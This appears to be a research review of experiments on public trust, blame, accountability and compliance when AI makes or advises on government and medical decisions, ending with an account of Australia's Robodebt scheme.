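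In *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Lee and Rich (2021) measured mistrust of health care among 187 participants, 45% of them Black, by asking them to rate statements about whether doctors and health workers treat people of their ethnic group well. A week later, the participants imagined sending photographs of their skin for cancer screening. Half read that a physician would examine the pictures, and half that an AI system would. The table shows how much they trusted the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

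| | AI decides | Physician decides | Advantage of physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low medical mistrust | 4.98 | 5.78 | 0.80 |
| High medical mistrust | 4.66 | 5.01 | 0.35 |

Lee and Rich conclude that mistrustful people trust AI and physicians equally, because the physician's advantage was statistically clear only in the low-mistrust group. But they tested each group separately, and a clear result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The physician's advantage differed between the groups by 0.45 points, with a standard error of about 0.36 by a rough calculation from the published figures, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 187 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a standardised interaction of about 0.4 or more.

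High mistrust went with 0.77 points less trust when a physician decided and 0.32 points less when AI did. At face value, this is evidence against the hypothesis, because mistrust mattered more when a human was involved. But the questionnaire asked about the healthcare system and the people in it, not about AI, so its scores resemble *P* more than *D*, and people who mistrust physicians naturally find a physician less reassuring. Also, as in the policing experiment, the AI replaced the human decision-maker, and nobody checked its decisions.

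Interviews with 21 people, some of them from the experiment, suggest why mistrust of doctors doesn't simply become trust in AI. Three interviewees thought that AI might get around doctors' bias against Black patients. Six others, all Black with medium or high mistrust, worried that the AI itself would be biased, and some asked how well it worked on darker skin. A Black woman with high mistrust said she had mostly been treated fairly because she had mainly seen Black or minority doctors. For her, the value of a human check might depend on the doctor.

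In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who distrust other people turn to AI instead, a mechanism they call "deferred trust". They gave 55 Colombian students 30 everyday questions, such as how to find out when the light bulb was invented or what to do about a wish for revenge. For each question, the students chose a guide from a list of AI chatbots, voice assistants, peers, adults and priests. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%.

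The researchers then modelled three situations in which students mostly preferred AI, and found that those with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. However, the models predicted poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the pattern may also arise because three of the five options were human, so a student who trusted none of them was left with AI or a voice assistant. Such a student would not necessarily object to a human checking the AI's answer.

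Better evidence for the idea comes from content moderation. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar report that people who distrust others tend to think better of machines. The 676 American participants saw a social media post and read whether AI, a human or both had flagged it as hate speech or suicidal ideation, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. The researchers attribute the pattern to a belief that machines are accurate, objective and free of ideological bias. Participants experienced with information technology trusted the AI less because they thought it would miss nuances of language.

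Molina recommends emphasising human involvement to people who think badly of AI moderation and the AI's accuracy to people who think well of it, which resembles the hypothesis. The design could test this advice, because *b*₄ would be positive if distrust of AI lowered trust less when a human and AI decided together than when AI decided alone. The reported findings instead concern who holds favourable or unfavourable views of machines. Participants also answered the questions about their general distrust after the demonstration, so it may have affected their answers.

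### Tests of the interaction itself

Very few experiments report how human involvement interacts with prior distrust or beliefs about regulation. None of those described here fully tests the hypothesis. A full test would measure participants' distrust of an AI system, then randomise whether a person can stop it, and report whether distrust predicts acceptance less strongly when a person can.

The most favourable evidence comes from the Hungarian experiment by Orbán and Stefkovics, in which automating the decision reduced trust more among people who worried more about privacy. A positive *b*₄ would produce this pattern. With 2,100 participants, the experiment could reliably detect an interaction of about 0.12. But privacy worries are only one reason to distrust AI. The experiment also measured trust rather than acceptance, and it did not isolate the effect of a human check on the AI.

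*Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) has the most suitable design for examining regulation. The researchers showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Each description randomly combined a level of autonomy, a level of precision and a type of regulator. Participants rated their support and their trust from 1 to 5, giving 5,040 ratings of each.

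Full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points compared with full human control, while a system that could switch between human and machine control received about as much support as a purely human one. Support did not clearly depend on whether government agencies, private industry or users regulated the system. Because autonomy and regulator varied independently, the same ratings could show whether the regulator affects support more when no human is in control, but the main analysis estimates the two effects separately. Even that comparison would test *b*₅ only loosely, because a participant who reads that a government agency regulates armed drones may still doubt that the agency enforces anything, and the study did not measure such doubts.

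The "trust paradox" in the title is that people supported AI more than they trusted it. If having a human in control lets people support a system they don't trust, this gap should be wider with a human than without one. Kreps and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and found nearly identical gaps of .051 for mixed control and .049 for full autonomy. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the average gap can stay the same while the link between support and trust across individuals grows stronger or weaker.

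*Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis at Leiden University, reports a smaller experiment. It used short descriptions of algorithmic decisions in Dutch local government to study how task complexity, human involvement and people's support for regulating algorithms affect the perceived legitimacy of the decisions. With 164 participants, the experiment could reliably detect a standardised interaction only if it was about 0.44 or larger. If human involvement reduced the coefficient for support for regulation from 0.40 to 0.20, the experiment would probably miss the difference.

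The equation may also need a further term, *DR*, because a signal of lawful status weakened the influence of worry about AI in the customer service experiment by Yoganathan and colleagues. If a regulator and an official can substitute for each other, the regulator should also reassure people more when there is no official. Testing that requires a three-way interaction, *DRH*, which means comparing the effect of distrust across four groups. This would take about four times as many people as testing a two-way interaction of the same size.

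## What changes when no person answers for the AI's action

When a department automates its refusal letters, staff can no longer stop a wrong one before it is sent, but the department can still explain the refusal afterwards and compensate the applicant for a mistake. Applicants may react quite differently depending on whether the department does these things, yet participants in experiments that "remove the human" are rarely told who, if anyone, remains responsible.

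### Stopping an action and answering for it

Accountability does not require control, because a party can explain an action and bear the consequences without having had the power to stop it.

| | Someone answers for the action | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can stop it** | An official reads each refusal, can change it and signs it | An anonymous contractor can cancel refusals, but nobody has to explain those that go out |
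| **Nobody can stop it** | A company is liable for what its autonomous system does, or a reviewer must sign but cannot really intervene | The system acts and nobody has to explain or pay |

The liable company and the powerless reviewer fall in the same category, but the company has more control. Although it cannot stop a particular action, it chose to sell the system, could have tested it and can withdraw it, while the reviewer had no say in any of this. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* describes such reviewers in hiring, who see the system's recommendation but not its reasoning and work under a process that rewards speed. The record lists their approval as a human decision without showing whether they had any practical alternative. To a job applicant, this nominal check looks the same as a real one.

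Many experiments move people from the top left of the table to the bottom row without specifying the column. In the EU budget experiment, for instance, the version in which AI decided alone removed both politicians' power to reject the budget and voters' ability to punish politicians for it.

Liu and Li (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own study, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*. They had 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read about a legal decision that turned out badly because the process gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, AI only searched documents. In another, it recommended a decision that a human could revise or reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the human mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

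Participants rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 in the first version, 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and 4.76. But the AI's abilities, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together, so Liu and Li conclude that they cannot separate their effects. A human confirmed the decision even in the third version, so the study cannot show how people react when no human confirms it.

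### Why accountability might raise acceptance

A department that must pay for wrongful refusals has a reason to test its software. Applicants who know this may expect fewer mistakes, even when no official reads the letters. Accountability also gives a veteran whose application was refused someone who must explain which medical record was missing and correct the decision. Some people also want a person or organisation to blame, whether or not they get their money back.

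These benefits depend on people holding someone to account, which they may do less when a machine acts. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews experiments with real payoffs. In one, by Feier and colleagues, participants punished people less for a failed task if they had delegated it to a machine, but not if they had delegated it to a human. An organisation that expects such leniency has less reason to be careful. In another, by Köbis and colleagues, people were more likely to request dishonest behaviour from an AI system when they could set it a goal or give it examples, because these indirect instructions made their intentions ambiguous.

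People can also be less willing to use AI when they must answer for it. Irlenbusch cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to algorithmic advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. If a claims official must answer for a piece of software, applicants might therefore accept it for that reason while the official resists it.

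### What its removal should do to distrust and doubts about the rules

No experiment described here has measured how the loss of accountability changes the influence of distrust or regulative legitimacy. But the earlier example of expected losses allows an inference. A wrongful refusal there costs $10,000, a successful appeal recovers $8,000 and an official catches four in five mistakes.

Most applicants think the software wrongly refuses one claim in ten and that appeals succeed half the time. A distrustful applicant thinks it wrongly refuses one in five. Another applicant trusts the software as much as most applicants do but thinks nobody enforces the rules. If nobody answers for the decision, no appeal can recover anything. The table shows how much more these two applicants expect to lose than most applicants.

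| Arrangement | Extra loss expected because of distrust | Extra loss expected because of doubt about the rules |
|---|---|---|
| An official checks, and the department answers | $120 | $80 |
| An official checks, but nobody answers | $200 | $0 |
| Nobody checks, but the department answers | $600 | $400 |
| Nobody checks and nobody answers | $1,000 | $0 |

Distrust matters most when no official checks the AI's action and nobody answers for it, as the hypothesis suggests. Doubts about the rules also matter more when the official stops checking, but they stop mattering when nobody answers for the action, because even people who believe in enforcement have no one to enforce the rules against. An experiment that removes control and accountability together could therefore find that regulative legitimacy has little influence, even though it would have mattered a great deal if only the official's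 check had been removed.

This prediction assumes that applicants know nobody is answerable. If a letter doesn't mention who is answerable, people who believe in the rules may assume the law makes someone responsible, while doubters may assume it doesn't. Regulative legitimacy could then matter more than before. The calculation also leaves out any carelessness that follows when nobody faces consequences, and any anger at having no one to blame.

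### Who should answer, and to whom

One experiment varied accountability while keeping the human checkpoint the same. Its 978 Chinese participants imagined they were about to receive a welfare subsidy. An AI system calculated the amount and staff at the social security bureau confirmed it. The scenarios varied who had to give an account (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and to whom (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated trust, fairness and acceptance, which the researchers treated as signs of perceived legitimacy.

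Participants gave the highest ratings when officials had to answer for the AI's action and the lowest when the AI system did. They most preferred that the responsible party answer to citizens and least preferred that it answer to experts. The researchers had expected participants to prefer experts to citizens. They suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government and therefore more interested in efficiency than in ethical risks.

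All the differences were small. Holding officials accountable instead of developers raised trust by about 0.15 standard deviations, and making them accountable to citizens instead of experts raised it by 0.13. The researchers point out that nothing went wrong in their story, and they expect people to care more about accountability after a mistake. The differences may also have been small because staff confirmed the amount in every version. If accountability matters mainly when nobody checks, this experiment would understate its importance.

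There was also no version in which nobody was accountable. The closest version made the AI system answerable for the action, since software can produce an explanation but cannot suffer consequences as an official can. The small gap between humans and AI in this role may mean that people care little about who answers, or that they assumed the bureau would step in anyway.

### Efficiency and the loss of control

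A British experiment described the risks of handing power to AI more directly. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, based it on principal-agent theory, which deals with people or organisations ("principals") that delegate tasks to others ("agents") they cannot fully observe or control. They argue that when governments delegate to AI, officials may be unable to tell how it reaches decisions, may lose the expertise they would need to take the work back, and may have no good way to challenge its mistakes.

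The researchers preregistered their main predictions and analysed answers from 1,198 people. Each participant read three texts, one each on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each text described either how humans do the work now or how AI could do it more efficiently. Some of the AI texts added a warning about one of the three problems.

Without a warning, the AI texts raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also strengthened people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points. With a warning, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. The share of people who scored above the midpoint on losing control was 45.4% for human officials and 81.6% after the warning about dependence on AI. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

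A government may gain trust when AI first makes its services faster, then lose it as wider use makes people aware of the risks. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". Their experiment cannot show that this happens over time, because participants learned about the benefits and risks within minutes.

The rise in trust may also be due more to the promised efficiency than to AI. One of the two statements measuring trust was "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions", and only the AI texts promised improvements. A text about human officials who had found a faster way to work might have raised trust just as much.

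Of the three warnings, the one about challenging mistakes comes closest to describing a loss of accountability. In a pretest, people who read it agreed 0.9 points less that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. But all three warnings had similar effects, so the experiment does not show that accountability matters more than understanding the AI or being able to replace it. The experiment also had no warning about human officials whom nobody could challenge, which might alarm people too. "Control" here meant citizens' control over government, which is broader than an official's power to stop a letter.

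The experiment therefore shows that people react badly when they learn about unaccountable AI. It did not measure their distrust of AI beforehand, so it cannot show whether distrustful people react more strongly.

### Where the blame goes

Some legal scholars have worried that officials could use AI to avoid blame when a decision goes wrong. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, writes that people instead place extra blame on judges who used AI. The evidence for extra blame is mixed.

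In two American surveys, a total of 2,765 participants considered a case in which a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale if the judge had followed an algorithm's advice than if the judge had decided alone, and about 6 points more if the judge had ignored an algorithm's advice to choose prison. Advice from a human probation officer had similar effects, so the extra blame was not specific to AI. In a further survey of 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically significant.

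The evidence is firmer that using AI did not reduce the blame respondents placed on the judge, although they also blamed the algorithm. Some seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the duty to use their own judgement. If people want a human involved partly so that they have someone to blame, a judge who uses AI still fills that role.

The result could differ when AI replaces a person rather than advising one. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, who is either a human or an AI system, instead bombs surrendering soldiers.

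People held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI system than when the pilot was human, but still less responsible than they held the human pilot. They also held the AI morally responsible, and its average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany. The average responsibility of the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions. Replacing the human pilot therefore shifted some blame to the general and some to an AI that nobody can meaningfully punish.

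People seem to blame the machine much less when they can also blame the companies behind it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants on average gave 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. A company might therefore escape some blame by making its software seem human, though this correlation does not prove that would work.

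Blame can also fall on a person who could do little to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who built and run it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters and designers had left out information the operators needed.

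A powerless reviewer in a benefits office could also take the blame for a system's failures. This might keep acceptance high after a scandal, because the public can blame the reviewer and go on trusting the system. But accountability would deter far less, since the people able to fix the software would suffer few consequences.

### Can there be harm for which nobody is to blame?

Philosophers have asked whether anyone has enough control to deserve blame when an AI system acts without an operator. Kneer and Christen trace the debate to an essay by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn. Matthias argued that people deserve blame only for what they can sufficiently control, and that designers and owners cannot predict what such a machine will do. Blaming the machine also makes little sense. The result is a "responsibility gap", harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. John Danaher explains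 in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Matthias thought society must either accept such gaps or do without the machines.

Others deny that a responsibility gap exists. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* distinguishes those who think there is no responsibility to assign from those who think ordinary methods already assign it, for example to a supervisor. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do.

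Much of the disagreement is about how much control a person needs to deserve blame. A department cannot predict every refusal its software will issue, but it can test the software, limit its use and withdraw it, so it is fair to blame the department for failing to do so. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger when a system causes harm that no reasonable test would have revealed.

Even then, the victim may have a remedy. The law can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, as summarised by Kneer and Christen, distinguish the gap in blame from a gap in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. An agency could close the second gap by keeping good records and answering questions, even if philosophers never agree about the first.

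Compensation and explanations may not satisfy people who want punishment. Danaher calls the mismatch between this desire and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment a "retribution gap", and warns that it could weaken trust in the rule of law. If so, unaccountable AI would slowly erode regulative legitimacy as people repeatedly saw harm go unpunished. Kneer and Christen found that participants still held someone responsible when an AI did the bombing, which fits the desire for punishment that Danaher describes. Their study did not measure trust in the law.

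### What could replace a checkpoint

An organisation that removes its human checkpoint can add other protections. These serve different purposes, and researchers have tested few of them for their effect on trust or acceptance.

| Substitute | What it provides | Effect in the experiments described here |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a human | Correction and explanation after the decision | Taking away the right of appeal made systems clearly less popular |
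| Company liability | Compensation and a reason to be careful | Not tested directly |
| Audit records | Evidence of what happened and who caused it | Not tested directly |
| Limits on scope | Less harm from any one mistake | Not tested separately |

The evidence is strongest for appeals. In the permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues, they mattered more to people than human involvement in the decision. An appeal to a person may also offer a kindness that better software would not. In a study by Bauer and Gill, cited by Irlenbusch, people saw it as an act of kindness when a human overrode an algorithm's score. But an appeal comes too late if the veteran has already missed a rent payment.

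Company liability fits how people already divide responsibility, since participants in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* gave about three-quarters of it to the programmer and the company. The Chinese experiment offers only a hint about the effect of liability, because developers there had to give an account but did not have to pay. RAND notes that judges and juries will have to decide who was at fault when people challenge AI decisions. Courts may struggle even to find the owner of an agent that acts across many services. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes ways for third parties and the state to hold either the AI itself or an entity associated with it accountable.

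Audit records could help with this. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system that uses records of what AI agents did, and of the authority people gave them, to work out what caused a particular harm, whereas the usual audit examines a system in general. But a record does not create accountability if nobody has a duty to read it or act on it, and applicants may never learn that it exists. It might do more for trust when a department uses it to explain a specific refusal.

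Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, combines several protections into five conditions for legitimate delegation to an AI agent:

- The user has authorised the activity and can withdraw permission.
- The agent's powers have clear limits, such as a maximum amount it can spend.
- The user can find out what the agent did and why.
- The user can interrupt, revise or refuse its actions.
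- The user keeps enough practical skill to supervise it.

The last condition addresses a problem that liability and audit records do not. Someone who has let an agent handle their finances for years may still have the right to overrule it but no longer know when to do so. Mateescu proposes the conditions as a standard for judging whether delegation is legitimate, and does not test whether meeting them makes people trust an agent more. The conditions also suit people who use AI better than people on whom others use it. A veteran never authorised the claims software and cannot withdraw permission, so a department would have to get its authority from the law rather than from the veteran.

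Unlike most safeguards, limits on scope can protect people even if nobody checks the decision or answers for it. Suppose the department lets its software refuse only claims worth up to $500. In the example of expected losses, the distrustful applicant would then expect to lose at most $50 more than others, compared with $1,000 more for a claim worth $10,000. Distrust should therefore affect acceptance much less, even though the software is no more reliable and still no official answers for its decisions. The limit would have to apply to the total refused as well as to each decision, because wrongly refusing a veteran $500 every month can still cost them thousands.

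## Whether people comply with decisions made without a human

We cannot infer whether people comply with automated decisions from evidence about whether they accept them. A student who gets an automatic demand to repay financial aid may distrust the software but pay anyway, because a dispute with debt collectors would cost more. Another student may trust a budgeting app but ignore everything it recommends.

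*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants and real payoffs. People followed investment recommendations more often when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from a financial professional. Yet most participants who could freely choose their adviser chose the professional, so their preferences alone would have wrongly predicted whose advice they followed more often.

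### Fair treatment and fear of penalties

According to the procedural justice theory of Tom Tyler, the psychologist on whose work Engel draws, people who find a procedure fair come to see the authority as legitimate. They then feel they ought to obey it, even when a decision goes against them and nobody is watching. Researchers in this field distinguish how authorities decide (neutrally and with care for accuracy, for instance) from how they treat people (with dignity and respect), as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach explain in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (2023).

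People may also obey because they fear the consequences of refusing. In the standard economic model of tax evasion, which Murakami and Taguchi (2022), in *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, trace to the early 1970s, a taxpayer compares the tax saved with the chance and cost of getting caught. For someone who cares only about the average result, cheating pays if:

*p* × (*T* + *F*) < *T*

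Here *T* is the tax owed, *F* is the fine added to it, and *p* is the chance of getting caught. With $1,000 of tax, a $500 fine and a 5% chance of getting caught, cheating costs $75 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Yet Engel notes that people follow most legal rules even when they have no reason to expect an audit, which fear of penalties cannot explain.

Automation can affect the two motives in opposite ways. Engel expects AI to make audits much cheaper. If software raised the chance of getting caught from 5% to 70%, cheating would cost $1,050 on average, so even a taxpayer who thought the system illegitimate would be better off paying. Payments could then rise while the tax office's legitimacy fell, and the office would discover that loss only where it could not check whether people complied.

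In Tyler's account, removing the human matters if it makes the procedure seem less fair. The student can type an explanation into a form but may doubt that anyone considered it. Being processed as a row of data may feel disrespectful. If the software has the wrong income on file, the student may have nobody to ask for a correction. But the procedure could also seem more neutral because software has no personal grudge against the student, although some people suspect algorithms of discrimination.

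There is some evidence that being heard affects how honestly people pay tax. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through tedious work and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. The more influence participants had over which organisations received the money, the more honestly they paid. But most correctly expected other participants to choose organisations that they liked too. Engel and colleagues concluded that people wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. A benefits office that let applicants comment on a decision but never changed it in response might therefore gain little.

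### Whether fairness requires human judgement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested the first step in Tyler's account, in which the procedure affects how fair people think it is. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online labour market and randomly assigned each to one of four procedures. Participants read how their procedure would work in three settings: sending police patrols to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school and matching refugees with places to live. They rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

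| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who uses an algorithm but always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm that no human can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the algorithm acting alone as the least fair of the four procedures, but only 0.25 points below a human acting alone, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. All four procedures scored above the midpoint of the scale. Participants rated a human who usually followed the algorithm about as fair as one who did all the work, which suggests that human review can preserve most of the perceived fairness even when it rarely changes the decision.

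Participants rated the most thorough combination of human and algorithm as fairest, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. But they disliked the algorithm acting alone about as much when the researchers held perceived accuracy constant, so expected errors did not explain that dislike. They may have felt that a decision made without a human denied them respect or a chance to be heard, but the researchers did not ask about either.

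Other studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review have mixed results. In one, people considered a human judge fairer than an algorithmic one. In another, students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly, and with less bias, than a human committee. So a procedure without a human does not always seem unfair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment did not measure legitimacy or compliance, so it cannot show whether a quarter-point difference in perceived fairness would change what people do.

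### From legitimacy to an intention to comply

*Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023) examined the later steps with 148 participants, mostly students, in a Munich laboratory. Participants played a game in groups of four. In each round, one player could send another up to 10 units of money, and the recipient got double that amount and decided how much to return. An automated "institution" told everyone to share so that both players ended up with equal amounts.

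In two versions of the game, the institution gave players a grade from A to E and lowered it when they returned too little. One version explained the scoring and the other did not. In a third version, the institution only reminded unfair players of the rule. After the game, participants rated the institution and said how much they would return if they played again and received 20 units, which was the measure of their intention to comply.

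People who thought the procedure was just also tended to think the institution was legitimate, with coefficients of .71 to .91 across the three versions. Perceived legitimacy predicted the intention to comply, but much less strongly (.17 to .28). Multiplying the coefficients within each version gives about .15 to .25 for the path from perceived justice to intention through legitimacy. This is the pattern Tyler's account predicts, but each version had only about 50 participants, who gave all their answers in one sitting.

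Explaining the scoring raised average perceived justice from 3.77 to 4.14 out of 5 and legitimacy from 3.50 to 3.78. But among participants who knew how the scoring worked, those who felt more controlled by the institution intended to comply less. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024), players relied more on the transparent system but also punished people with low scores more harshly.

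Software ran the institution in every version, so the experiment cannot show what a human would have added. It does suggest that an agency could recover some legitimacy by explaining its automated decisions.

### Instructions and advice from software

Experiments on workplace instructions come closer to measuring obedience. In four of them, 1,701 online participants in total received discriminatory instructions from a human or AI supervisor. In one, participants acted as human resources officers and recommended a pay cut for a single parent. The supervisor then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. On average, participants moved 31% of the way from their first recommendation to this figure when the supervisor was human, and 24% when it was an AI.

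The difference persisted when participants believed that real money was at stake. They recommended a bonus for a partner in the study, whom they believed to be an unemployed single parent, and the supervisor told them to give only 8 cents. They moved 40% of the way for the human and 29% for the AI. (The researchers later revealed the deception and paid everyone the full bonus.)

The researchers suspected that people obey AI less because they see it as having less of a mind. In support of this, participants obeyed a human supervisor described as having little empathy and foresight no more than they obeyed an AI. But they did not obey the AI more when it was given a human name, a human voice and supposed emotions, so perceived mind only partly explains the result.

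General distrust of AI does not explain the disobedience well either. If distrust were the cause, the human supervisor's advantage should have been larger among people with reservations about AI, but in an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, it was larger among those who expected AI to be beneficial.

It was better to disobey these instructions, but people also follow ethical advice less when it comes from an AI supervisor. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, attribute this to people worrying less about how an AI will judge them. If a benefits office replaced its managers with software, its staff might therefore be more willing to disobey both improper and proper orders.

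Advice differs from a decision because nobody has to follow it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had less influence.

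People followed the chatbot as much as before, even though the disclosure gave them a reason to expect bad faith and the final decision was theirs. This shows that a person's own approval can provide little protection. Some participants may have overlooked the disclosure or thought it unimportant, so the result does not show that distrust is harmless.

Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, designed an experiment on this question for 403 people in the EU. A digital adviser belonging to either a bank or an independent provider recommends a mix of cash, bonds and shares, and participants then choose their own. The experiment measures how far their choice departs from the recommendation. Afterwards, participants read that either all customers or only wealthy ones can reach human support, and rate how fair and legitimate this is.

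The draft's figures are not evidence of how people behave, because its abstract describes the results as "simulated placeholders for workflow/testing only", and the text and tables give different estimates for the same effect. In these placeholder results, the adviser's identity made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice, and restricting human support to the wealthy made the policy seem much less fair. Even with final data, the experiment could not show whether access to a human makes people follow advice, because participants learn about that access only after they have set their portfolios.

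### Paying tax to a computer

Murakami and Taguchi measured compliance directly in a laboratory game at a Japanese university. Over 20 rounds, 78 students playing taxpayers learned their true income and decided how much of it to report. For 38 of them the auditor was another student, and for the other 40 it was a computer that followed a published table of audit probabilities. Everyone kept their earnings, so taxpayers could make money by underreporting their income.

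Taxpayers reported 78.1% of their income to human auditors and 76.1% to the computer. This small difference was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for income, earlier audits and personal characteristics, but it may not apply to everyone. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, men reported less to the computer than to a human, while women reported more.

The results for generous and selfish people are harder to interpret. Participants who tended to share money with others reported 84.5% to humans and 77.6% to the computer, while the rest reported 76.7% and 75.1%. The averages suggest that the auditor mattered mainly to generous people, but in separate regressions the computer had a clear effect only on selfish people. With so few taxpayers, neither pattern is reliable.

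Distrust is only one possible reason for the overall difference. The human auditors could depart from the table, so taxpayers could not be sure how often they would check. In another Japanese experiment, human auditors collected more tax than any of three fixed audit rules, and the researchers suggested that this uncertainty was the reason. Taxpayers may also have felt guilty about cheating a fellow student, whereas they might feel no guilt about lying to a computer even if they trusted it to be accurate and fair. According to Murakami and Taguchi, Cohn and colleagues found about three times as much cheating when people interacted with a machine as with a human.

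A field experiment in Senegal shows that officials' compliance matters too. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) reports that tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits and an algorithm selected the rest. The algorithm-selected audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89% less evasion. The experiment did not test whether taxpayers obey an algorithm, but automated selection will do little to deter evasion if the audits do not happen.

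### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what people did when a government removed human checks from real demands for money. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no details of their pay, it treated their earnings as the same every fortnight.

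This assumption, called income averaging, could produce false debts. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and claim benefits only during the other six, when they earned nothing. Averaging spreads the income over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have had unreported income while on benefits.

Staff had used averaging before, according to BTW Media. Automation increased the scale and made recipients responsible for finding the evidence. They had to enter old pay details online or get records from former employers, and if they did not, the system could rely on the average. Information Age reports that the department automated its existing procedures and removed humans from the process so that it could start as many cases in a week as it usually did in a year. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal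 magazine LSJ.

Officials knew by early 2015 that the scheme might be unlawful. In January and February of that year, the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might require a change in the law, but the proposal that later went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. It then admitted in a class action that it had lacked a proper legal basis for the debts, as the law firm Maurice Blackburn explains.

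*Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports that in June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later uncovered new evidence. The court set the first settlement aside and considered a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026).

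Nearly nine in ten of the people the government pursued paid at least something, although it collected less than half of the money it claimed. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that the government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. Paying did not necessarily mean that people considered the demands legitimate. The government used private debt collectors, and some people may have paid because they could not find payslips from years earlier or assumed that an official letter must be right.

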